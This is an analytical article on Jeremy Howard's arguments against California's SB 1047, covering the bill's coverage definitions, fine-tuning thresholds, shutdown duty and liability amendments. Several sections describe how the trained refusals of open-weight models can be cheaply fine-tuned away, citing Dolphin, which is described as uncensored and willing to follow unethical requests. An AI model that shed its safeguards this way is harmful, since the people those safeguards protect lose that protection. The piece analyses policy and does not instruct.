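# Jeremy Howard and Answer.AI's opposition to California's SB 1047

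## The bill and its critic

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, and both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher who co-founded fast.ai and the company Answer.AI, argued that regulating the development and release of models rather than their use would end the open release of the strongest ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His concerns included which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

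Howard, Answer.AI's chief executive, made his case in a letter to the bill's authors on 29 April and in two essays that June. He described the letter, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, as a personal submission, not an official Answer.AI statement. The longer essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), appeared on the company's website under his own name. The opposition attributed to Answer.AI is therefore mostly Howard's own.

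### Howard's work

Howard had founded several companies before he turned to teaching. The last, Enlitic, applied deep learning (the training of many-layered networks on data) to medical diagnosis. In 2016 he started fast.ai with Rachel Thomas, a mathematician and data scientist. In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) complained that training a model was still slow, hit-or-miss manual work, and that the people who best understood the problems worth solving could not do it themselves. He wanted to take the technology out of the hands of "a small and exclusive group of mathematicians". Fast.ai offered a course, Practical Deep Learning, and a software library, fastai, both free. By 2024 Howard counted more than five million views of the course.

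Howard also co-wrote an influential paper on language models, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018). It presented a method called ULMFiT for sorting texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Howard and Ruder first trained a model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words, to teach it general patterns of English. They then trained it further on texts from the task, and finally trained a classifier on top. The first stage took the most computing, but it didn't have to be repeated for each new task. The method cut errors by 18 to 24 percent on most of six standard datasets. On film reviews, a model trained with 100 labelled examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones did as well as one trained from scratch with 100 times as many labelled examples.

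In his letter Howard says that all of today's language models rest on this approach. That gives one paper generous credit, since Dai and Le had fine-tuned a language model in 2015, as Howard and Ruder acknowledge, though Dai and Le's version needed millions of documents from the target field. Still, ULMFiT was an early example of the economics behind the dispute over SB 1047. One party pays for a very expensive first training, and a great many others can adapt the result cheaply.

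Answer.AI planned to make its living from that second step. Howard launched it in December 2023 with Eric Ries, the creator of the Lean Startup method for building companies, and $10 million from the investor Decibel. Howard (2023) explained in *A new old kind of R&D lab* that the lab would look for practical uses of existing models and study how best to fine-tune the smaller ones, rather than try to build artificial general intelligence. He therefore had a commercial stake in the dispute, because Answer.AI needed other people's models to stay available. But his conviction predated that stake, since fast.ai had given its work away for seven years before Answer.AI existed. Fast.ai joined the company only in November 2024, after the veto, as Howard (2024) announced in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*.

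### Weights and open release

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a long calculation on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. Together with the model's code, they determine what the model does, so anyone who has both has the model. A base model has finished its long first training and can continue a text, but nobody has yet adapted it to a job. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Companies use it to make a base model answer questions politely and refuse some of them.

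A developer can offer a model to the public while keeping the weights on its own machines, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can then watch for abuse, close accounts, change the model or switch it off. A developer can also publish the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Models released this way are called open-weight, though Howard calls them "open source".

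Publishing a model's weights is in practice irreversible. Users can run the files on private computers with no connection to the developer and pass copies to others, and taking down the original download does not affect those copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it only lets the developer go to court, not disable the model. Users can also remove the refusals trained into a model. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out that Meta trained Llama to refuse help with cyberattacks and bomb-making but probably cannot stop a stranger from fine-tuning those refusals away.

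### The essay of 2023

Howard's objection to SB 1047 predated the bill. In May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, Howard used that argument against a particular kind of law in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developing and deploying the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. One of them, Yo Shavit, helped Howard strengthen the critique.

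The argument starts from the generality of the models. Like the maker of a computer or a pen, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If a regulator demands that guarantee anyway, the developer can comply only by keeping the model in-house and offering the public a narrow service built on it. People inside the company still have the whole model, which Howard thought was vastly more powerful than any such restricted service.

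In his view, how much this matters depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress stalls, the rules are at worst unnecessary and give established firms some protection from competitors. He wrote that this would be a shame, but "we can live with it". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, a handful of firms will control it, and everyone else will have a strong motive to train a rival model or steal the weights. He estimated that a rival would cost about $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. The rules would then fail to stop the rich and the unscrupulous, but would shut out the rest of society. To enforce them seriously, states would have to police what citizens do on their own computers.

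Under the heading "Regulate usage, not development", Howard argued that a model only calculates, and that harm becomes possible when somebody connects it to something that can act. He proposed that the law instead hold people who misuse models liable, set rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, and require disclosure when anyone links an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted society to secure the infrastructure itself. He acknowledged that securing every benchtop DNA printer, for example, would be a big job, but argued that it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. He thought open models would help because far more people could then look for threats and work on defences.

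The white paper had anticipated part of this. It argued that developers often cannot know what a model can do without intensive testing, and that sector-specific rules would probably miss some of the gravest risks. Howard called the first point a non sequitur and the second an assumption. But his own proposal assumes that defenders with open access will stay ahead of attackers with the same access. His evidence came from open-source software and computer security, where a fix can spread about as fast as the flaw. It is less clear that this holds for a pathogen, and liability after the event deters only people who expect to be caught.

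### The text of April 2024

SB 1047 placed duties on model developers, and Howard thought they should have none. But it did not set up a licensing system. Developers would assess their own models and would not need to wait for a government agency's approval, according to the bill's supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill.

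When Howard wrote his letter, the current version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) was dated 16 April. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and supporters said no existing model was that large. But it also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, what a 10^26 model could do in 2024. Because that standard stayed at the 2024 level while training methods improved, a later and much cheaper model might meet it. The bill had no minimum cost until the 5 June version added a $100 million threshold.

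The bill's concern was with what it called hazardous capabilities. A covered model had one if it could enable any of the following critical harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
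- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to produce it. The bill also defined a "derivative model" broadly, as any copy, modified or not, and any combination of the model with other software. The duties fell on the original developer, which had to take precautions against what others might make from its model. Someone who only built an application on another company's model was not a "developer" under the bill, which spared small firms.

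Before training began, the developer had to secure the weights against accidental release and theft, including theft by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to shut the model down, and to follow guidance from the state and the federal standards institute. It also had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or enable a derivative with one, or else that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

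The developer had to do more testing after training. Before any "commercial, public, or widespread use", a phrase broad enough to cover free downloads as well as paid services, it had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused such harm. Again, the developer could not proceed if an unreasonable risk remained. Afterwards it had to submit a yearly certification to the state under penalty of perjury and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

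A developer could avoid most of these requirements through the "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. It could claim the exemption before training if the new model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable than a model that was already exempt or plainly lacked such capabilities. Otherwise, it could claim the exemption after training, based on its tests. A developer that made an honest mistake in claiming the exemption before training was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

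The exemption was the natural route for open-weight models. According to the supporters' explainer, developers could open-source any covered model once they had tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked the listed capabilities. Eligibility therefore depended on how confidently a developer could rule out capabilities that other people's fine-tuning might add. The exemption was removed that summer. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 18 June hearing, lists the removal among the committee's amendments.

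The shutdown duty raised the same difficulty more sharply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, called it a "kill switch". The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The duty was manageable if "a person" meant the developer, but no developer of an open-weight model could perform it if the phrase meant anyone who held a copy.

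A new Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology would receive the certifications, issue guidance, publish anonymised incident reports and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI. The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and a civil penalty. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. A court could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

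### Chronology

The legislature amended the bill ten times, seven of those times after Howard's letter, so an objection to one version may not apply to a later one. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), reproduces the official record of actions and votes.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 16 April: the Senate amends it into the form that Howard first criticises.
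- 29 April: Howard writes his letter to the bill's authors.
- 30 April: the Senate amends the bill again, and once more on 16 May.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32 votes to 1.
- 5 June: the Assembly makes its first amendments, adding the $100 million test and dropping the clause on similar performance.
- 17 June: Howard publishes *What policy makers need to know about AI*.
- 19 June: he publishes a follow-up on the bill's definition of artificial intelligence.
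- 20 June: the Assembly amends the bill again, removing the limited duty exemption.
- 3 July: the Assembly adopts a further set of amendments.
- 19 and 22 August: the Assembly amends the bill for the last two times.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes it, 48 votes to 16.
- 29 August: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30 votes to 9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes the bill.

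## Howard's case against the bill

### The letter of 29 April

Howard wrote a short letter to the bill's authors in a personal capacity. He commended the aim of developing AI safely, then listed, with little supporting argument, four ways he expected the bill to harm open-source developers.

Howard called the definition of a covered model "extremely broad". He feared that it would take in many open models of minimal risk and could "inadvertently criminalize" people doing useful work, although the bill's penalties were civil except for perjury. He also objected to the bill's treatment of dual-use tools, which can be used for harm as easily as for good. He repeated his 2023 argument that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot rule out its misuse, this time comparing models to word processors and web browsers. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argued, only big companies with well-funded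 legal teams would create such tools. He said that open-source developers often lack the resources to deal with rules like the bill's requirements to have a shutdown capability, file reports, and follow "covered guidance", a term he thought ambiguous. Finally, he expected fear of legal trouble to discourage open development altogether.

Howard thought the bill could make AI less safe. Outside experts can look for flaws in a published model, and he wrote that nearly all academic research on AI, including safety and security research, builds on open source. A field with many independent developers also has fewer single points of failure than one controlled by a few large companies. He added that the cost of fees, audits and lawyers would keep small firms out, and that researchers would avoid promising work for fear of triggering the bill.

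Howard asked the legislature to regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, rather than place duties on developers. He also wanted support for open-source development, industry standards for responsible practice, and money for government agencies to build their own expertise.

Three of the four objections left room for compromise, since legislators could narrow a definition, trim a reporting duty or reassure developers about penalties. The dual-use objection left very little, because if the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot prevent its misuse, the maker cannot comply with a duty to prevent it, however that duty is worded. The letter covers this point in one short paragraph and an analogy. Howard made the technical argument for it seven weeks later.

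### Release and deployment

Howard wrote his essay of 17 June for legislators without a background in AI. He said he would ask only whether the bill's text would achieve its aims, not whether those aims were right. He took the aims from Senator Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* of 20 May (Wiener, 2024), which said that Wiener and his staff "deliberately crafted this aspect of the bill" so that open-source developers could comply. Howard quoted the line as a commitment about the whole bill, but in context it refers only to the shutdown duty, which Wiener said applied to models still in the original developer's possession. Wiener did list the freedom to open-source among his guiding principles, and he promised to protect it "in the vast majority of cases". Howard therefore had fair grounds for holding the bill to that aim, but Wiener had left room for exceptions, presumably among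 the most powerful models, which were the ones at issue in Howard's essay.

Howard's argument depends on the distinction between "release" and "deployment", two words he complained the bill used without defining. He used "release" to mean making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for payment. He used "deployment" to mean creating and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT or the interface through which other companies' programs call OpenAI's models. (In the 2023 essay he had written of "development" and "usage".) OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deployed their strongest models without releasing them, so a law on release would not hurt them and might even help them.

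Howard wanted the law to cover only deployment. He counted a company's internal use of its own model as deployment, and saw no safety reason to treat it differently from other deployment. His proposal is therefore stricter than it may sound, since a laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own staff would still fall under the rules.

Howard's argument against regulating the release of models starts with what a released model consists of. He printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, then among the strongest open models, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The program that uses them has fewer than 300 lines and does almost nothing but multiply lists of numbers and add up the results. He granted that people can use a model to do harm but argued, as he had in 2023, that no harm occurs until somebody connects the output to something else, such as a chat window or another company's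 computers.

He applied the same reasoning to training. A developer starts with random weights, runs text through the model, compares the output with a target (usually the next word), adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target, and repeats this many times. The bill required a working shutdown capability before training began, but Howard saw nothing in this process to shut down. He allowed that a partly trained model can do damage in one case, when the developer connects it to outside systems, perhaps to evaluate it. But he classed that as internal deployment, which his preferred law would already cover.

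Howard also did not think that harm depended on a model's size. He cited Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe and led to suicides. Legislators have long experience with such deployed systems. Developers can test the whole system and add human oversight, an appeals process and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. Many harmful uses, such as theft and illegal racial profiling, are already crimes or civil wrongs.

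### Qwen and Dolphin

Howard argued that a developer who trains a model to behave well cannot ensure that it will keep behaving well after release. His example was Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Leonard Lin had tested its chat version with politically sensitive questions in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The answers followed the Chinese government's line that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps in Xinjiang were "a complete lie". Howard compared these with answers from Dolphin 2.9.2, a model that independent developers had made from Qwen 2. Dolphin's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and estimated that a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims were in detention.

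By Howard's figures, the fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent of the time Alibaba spent training Qwen 2. Under the bill at the time, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model unless the modifier used more than 25 percent of the original computing power. That threshold was more than 800 times Dolphin's share. If such a law had covered Qwen 2, Alibaba would have been responsible for a model that contradicted its own. Howard chose an example whose result most American readers would welcome, but he pointed out that the technique could also be used for harm.

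Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes report in the model's description, *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B*, that they started from Alibaba's base model, not the chat version that Lin had questioned. They had therefore fine-tuned the same base model as Alibaba towards different answers, rather than removing the censorship from a finished product. This makes little difference to Howard's argument, because a developer that releases a base model releases a version without its later safety training.

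The Dolphin team used a machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. That is far more powerful than a home computer, but Howard called such equipment "modestly-sized", and it was modest compared with what the original training required. The team describes Dolphin as uncensored and ready to comply with unethical requests, and advises anyone who offers it as a service to add safeguards first. Howard also thought safeguards belonged at that stage. An important limit of the example is that it demonstrates a cheap change in what a model will say, whereas the bill was mainly about what a model could enable people to do.

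Legislative staff also had doubts about the threshold. In the California Legislature's analysis for the hearing of 18 June, they proposed replacing the 25 percent with a fixed 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model a covered one. They questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The staff proposed letting a state agency revise the thresholds from 2027, while Howard wanted to drop the duty.

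Howard argued that anyone can cheaply adapt a released model to any purpose, so no developer can show before release that it is safe. The bill required developers to show this, so he concluded that it would in effect ban the open release of every model above the threshold and leave the public with only commercial services. He wrote that a company can build safeguards into a system but has no equivalent way to build them into a model.

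The second step depends on how much the bill required developers to show. Howard described the duty as checking that a model cannot cause harm. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

Howard thought that AI models were among many technologies that cannot be made safe. People can also abuse pen and paper, the printing press, the internet and encryption, and authorities have tried to control most of them. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the Church's permission before publishing, and in the early 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let it access private communications. Howard preferred the targeted laws that the United States adopted in other cases, such as those against libel. The comparison supports his case only if the worst misuse of a future model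 could be contained about as well as the worst misuse of a printing press, which he did not argue in the essay.

### The missing base models

So far the argument assumed that the bill covered large models. Howard also claimed that, as written, it covered almost none.

The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model does not fit this description without "a very broad and creative interpretation", because its developer has trained it only to predict missing words. Yet the base model accounts for more than 99 percent of the computing that goes into a finished model. The bill would not cover fine-tuned versions either, because their makers do too little training of their own to reach the 10^26 threshold. Howard also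 expected developers to find many easy ways around the rules by merging and combining models from different sources.

The bill would regulate almost nothing if courts read the definition narrowly, but a broad reading would cover base models and so, by the earlier argument, block their open release. Howard warned legislators not to fix the narrow reading by deleting the phrase about influencing environments, because the bill would then cover base models.

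Howard proposed fixing the bill by changing "model" to "system". A "covered system" would be one whose component models had together used more computing than the threshold, counting all merges, fine-tunes and ensembles (groups of models working together). The bill's duties would apply when somebody deployed such a system, and anyone could release model weights of any size. Howard presented this as a simple edit and called the existing definition "a good one".

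But the edit would have moved the whole burden from the company that trained a covered model to whoever built an application on it, because the computing behind the borrowed model would count towards the total. A start-up running a very large open model would therefore have taken on duties that the bill spared it. Howard had objected to the bill in April partly on behalf of small firms, but in June he did not discuss what burden his alternative would place on them.

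### Forecasts

Howard expected open development to leave the state if the legislature insisted on regulating the release of models, because many people regard open AI as a democratic principle and would not readily give it up. He thought the largest open models would come from big companies, from national or academic collaborations, or from volunteers pooling their computers, as Folding@home volunteers had done for medical research. Stanford and the University of California could not contribute to these collaborations, and Meta would have to move its work elsewhere. He also predicted a partisan split. Florida and Texas were already courting Californian entrepreneurs with promises of greater freedom, and Republican states would have a new grievance to exploit.

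Americans who wanted full access to a model would increasingly rely on China. Howard already rated two Chinese open models, Qwen 2 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, as generally stronger than Llama 3, their only real competitor.

He counted this as a loss for safety as well as for industry. To understand a model, researchers need its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. Howard noted that safety groups at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stressed the need for direct access. A company can grant that access without publishing anything, but it then decides which researchers get it. He closed by asking how likely it was that an open superintelligent AI would save humanity from extinction, a possibility he thought the safety debate had left out. His forecasts all depend on developers of large open models being unable to comply with the bill.

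### Where the definition came from

Two days later, in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a bill to give California law a single definition of artificial intelligence. The committee had combined the key ideas of existing definitions from the United States and abroad, and Howard noticed that they all described a system. He concluded that SB 1047 used the definition for something it was never meant to cover.

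The record partly supports him. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April 2024 analysis, *AB 2885*, traces the wording to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had defined AI as a "machine-based system". The analysis distinguishes an AI from its "model", meaning the algorithm it develops in training, and adds that the definition need not cover an AI that affects nothing around it.

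However, SB 1047's definition derives less directly from AB 2885 than Howard believed. The same analysis lists SB 1047's wording separately, as one of a dozen competing definitions, and that wording already contained the phrase about physical or virtual environments. The committee also wanted a broad definition that would cover "the greatest possible number of technologies and applications", and left individual bills to narrow it. A reading that excludes nearly every large model is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

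Legislators kept nearly the same wording in two other bills that defined artificial intelligence. Governor Newsom signed the first, AB 2885, on 28 September 2024, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *California seeks to have consistent definition of artificial intelligence* (2024). He vetoed SB 1047 the next day. The second, SB 53, followed a year later and used the wording to define an "artificial intelligence model", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

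Howard described the bill's coverage as extremely broad in April and as close to nil in June. The text changed in between, but that does not explain the difference, because the two complaints concern separate clauses. In April he cited the definition of a "covered model", which still included the open-ended clause on similar performance. That complaint was reasonable, and the amendments of 5 June largely addressed it.

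In June Howard attacked the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which is worded identically in the 16 April text. A covered model had to meet that definition, so a flaw that left the June bill covering almost nothing would have done the same to the April bill. The two complaints therefore cannot both be right about what the bill legally covered. They are compatible only as the two halves of his dilemma. On an ordinary reading the April bill was broad, and on a literal reading the bill covered almost nothing all along. Howard seems to have noticed the literal reading only in June, when he wrote that he had "recently studied" the bill and discovered the problem.

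### Control or access

In his 17 June essay, Howard assured readers that a law confined to deployment would not reduce safety. He took this back in the sequel, though he did not present it as a retraction. He wrote that a law placing the duty on those who use a model "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". It would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. Attacks with biological weapons and cyberattacks on power grids are normally deliberate, so a bill confined to deployment would have had little effect on several of the harms that Wiener most wanted to prevent.

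Howard argued that no law could avoid the problem, because nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a model before it becomes part of a system. He called this a "basic mathematical necessity" and believed that no technical expert disputed it. He concluded that legislators had to choose between two policies, not that the repair was wrong. They could effectively ban the release of large models, which would give society more control but reserve direct access for the employees of big technology companies. Alternatively, they could allow release and accept that both well-meaning and malicious people could make full use of the models. He complained that no politician or sponsor of the bill had openly faced this choice. In the sequel, he declined to argue for either side, saying his 2023 essay had already made his view clear.

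This argument is more candid than the one Howard had published two days earlier. It replaces a supposed drafting error with a disagreement about whom to trust with a powerful technology, and careful readers of the bill could differ on that question. But the choice is as stark as Howard made it only if a developer can offer no useful assurance short of a guarantee. Wiener's open letter had described a middle course, in which developers would test for a few extreme hazards, take reasonable precautions against any they found, and release the model with some risk remaining.

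## The replies to Howard and the points in dispute

Howard and the bill's supporters agreed on more than their tone suggested. Supporters accepted that nobody can recall a published model and that no test can prove a model safe. But they denied that SB 1047 required either, and they thought that if a model could not meet the bill's standard, the problem was with the model rather than the bill.

### The case for the bill

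In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener said he had rejected automatic liability for damage, a state licence for new models and a right for the public to sue. He added that Californians could already sue the developer of a model of any size for failing to take reasonable care.

Wiener went further on 1 July in a letter to two start-up investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) said that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This understated the bill's reach at the time, because the June text allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Legislators did not tie penalties to harm or an imminent threat until August.

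The same letter answered Howard's prediction that developers would leave the state. The duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so Meta could not have escaped them by moving its open-model work to Texas. This is a good reply to that prediction but a weaker one to the concern about open release, because a company that can't escape a rule by moving may stop publishing its weights.

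Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who later published a *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), answered Howard's April letter point by point. He thought the bill would cover no open model then available, and at most one in training, the largest version of Llama 3. He also thought researchers and small firms would have no obligations unless they trained a covered model from scratch. Howard had worried about well-intentioned developers, and Mowshowitz replied that a law has to depend on whether people meet its requirements, not on whether they mean well. He argued that if the rules were harder on open models, it was because such models cannot be safeguarded against dangerous use.

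Howard's objection to the shutdown duty lost its force over the summer. Mowshowitz thought even the April text exempted copies outside the developer's control. He regretted this because it meant nobody could stop a dangerous model once it was public. The June amendments limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the same limit to the covered model itself.

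None of this refutes Howard's main claim, and some of it concedes the point. Wiener told developers who found a hazardous capability to install reasonable safeguards. A company can do that with a model it runs itself, but users may remove the safeguards from a published model. The bill probably would have stopped the open release of models above some level of capability. Howard thought this would be harmful, while the bill's supporters thought preventing release in those cases was its purpose.

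### Did the definition leave out base models?

Howard argued in June that a base model, which only predicts missing words, does not generate "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". That phrase derives from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of such outputs. SB 1047 leaves out the examples, but the first of them, predictions, is what a base model produces. The definition also requires only that outputs *can* influence an environment, and a predicted word can do that once somebody connects the model to a screen or another program.

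Howard's better point was that the OECD had defined a system, not a model. Wiener did not address it, responding instead to Y Combinator's complaint that courts might apply the same definition to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software". Critics thus disagreed about whether the definition covered almost nothing or almost everything. Wiener replied that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, that legislators had worked with European officials to match the EU's AI Act, and that the computing and cost thresholds narrowed the bill's scope.

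The rest of the bill counts against Howard's reading. Its duties began before a developer "initially trains" a covered model, and the product of initial training is a base model. If base models fell outside the definition, those duties would have had almost nothing to apply to. Courts usually try to avoid that result. The final text also required courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

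By then the wording had also changed. The June text used the disputed phrase to define an "artificial intelligence model", while the enrolled bill used it to define "artificial intelligence" and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined. The enrolled bill did define a model weight as a number "in an artificial intelligence model that is adjusted through training", a definition that refers to the object Howard thought the bill had missed.

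Later research supports Howard's complaint about the vocabulary more than his conclusion. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and searched regulations, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model. Most regulatory definitions derived from the OECD's work, which had added to the confusion between the two. They propose a distinction close to Howard's, in which a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A base model is plainly a model under that proposal.

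### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy?

Under the April text, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much training someone else added. Mowshowitz agreed with critics that this was a real flaw. A company could have taken a harmless open model and used ten times its original computing to train it further, and the first developer would still have been responsible for the result. He proposed a cut-off based on the share of computing added, and suggested 10, 25 or 50 percent. *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported that Wiener also promised a change so that developers would not be liable once someone else had "significantly" fine-tuned their model.

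Much then depended on what counted as significant. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations, fine-tuning it with 0.03 percent of that, the same proportion as in Howard's Dolphin example, would take 3 × 10^22 operations.

| Version | Fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility | Position of a 3 × 10^22 fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original computing, here 2.5 × 10^25 operations | About 1/830 of the limit, so the original developer answers |
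| 20 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | 1/1,000 of the limit, so the original developer answers |
| August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | The fine-tuner has no duties, but the original developer's position is less clear |

For a model of this size, the 20 June rule was slightly stricter on the original developer than the one it replaced, because the limit rose from 25 to 30 percent of the original training compute. It was more lenient for developers of larger models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the limit fell from 25 percent to 3. Under both versions, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes that used little compute.

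The Assembly privacy committee's staff proposed the fixed limit but doubted that developers could be responsible for that much added training, noting that roughly 200,000 tokens can begin to change a model's behaviour. This is strong evidence that a little training can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can add dangerous capabilities, since a model can learn a new tone or political line from a few examples without learning any virology. The staff expected research to eventually show how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

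Mowshowitz thought that the case for holding the original developer responsible was stronger if its model could be made dangerous cheaply. One critic had compared the rule to blaming a stationer for what customers write in a blank book. Mowshowitz replied that most of the cost of a dangerous book is in the writing, not the paper. If a small fine-tune is enough to make a model useful to someone building a weapon, the original developer has done most of the work. The blank book is a fair comparison only when the fine-tuning costs about as much as the original training. A developer can contribute most of the work, as Mowshowitz argued, and still have little control over cheap fine-tuning, which was Howard's concern.

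The enrolled August text classed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the fine-tune in the example would cost about $30,000. Under a literal reading, that fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, and Howard's objection would have largely disappeared.

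That was probably not the intention. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the $10 million figure as protection for people who fine-tune models and did not present it as relief for the original developer. Other clauses also kept that developer involved. A copy combined with other software still counted as a derivative, and the developer's tests had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. The bill also covered harm that the original model had "materially enabled", and a court could have found that the model had enabled harm through a modified copy.

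### What the August amendments did to liability

In April the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not be dangerous. The August text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which is what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The final text called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

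The amendments also limited a developer's liability to critical harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model had made no material contribution. Calvin gave the example of a malicious person who makes a safe model dangerous. The original developer would not be liable if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

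Calvin's test does little to resolve the case that worried Howard. Nobody can build a 10^26-operation model from scratch for $30,000, so if a fine-tune that cheap produced a dangerous model, the original model would almost certainly have contributed to the danger.

The amendments removed the bill's perjury provision, and with it the basis for Howard's fear of criminal penalties. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The caps on those penalties, 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, were now based only on the cost of the training computation. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Damages were separate and uncapped, and could be punitive.

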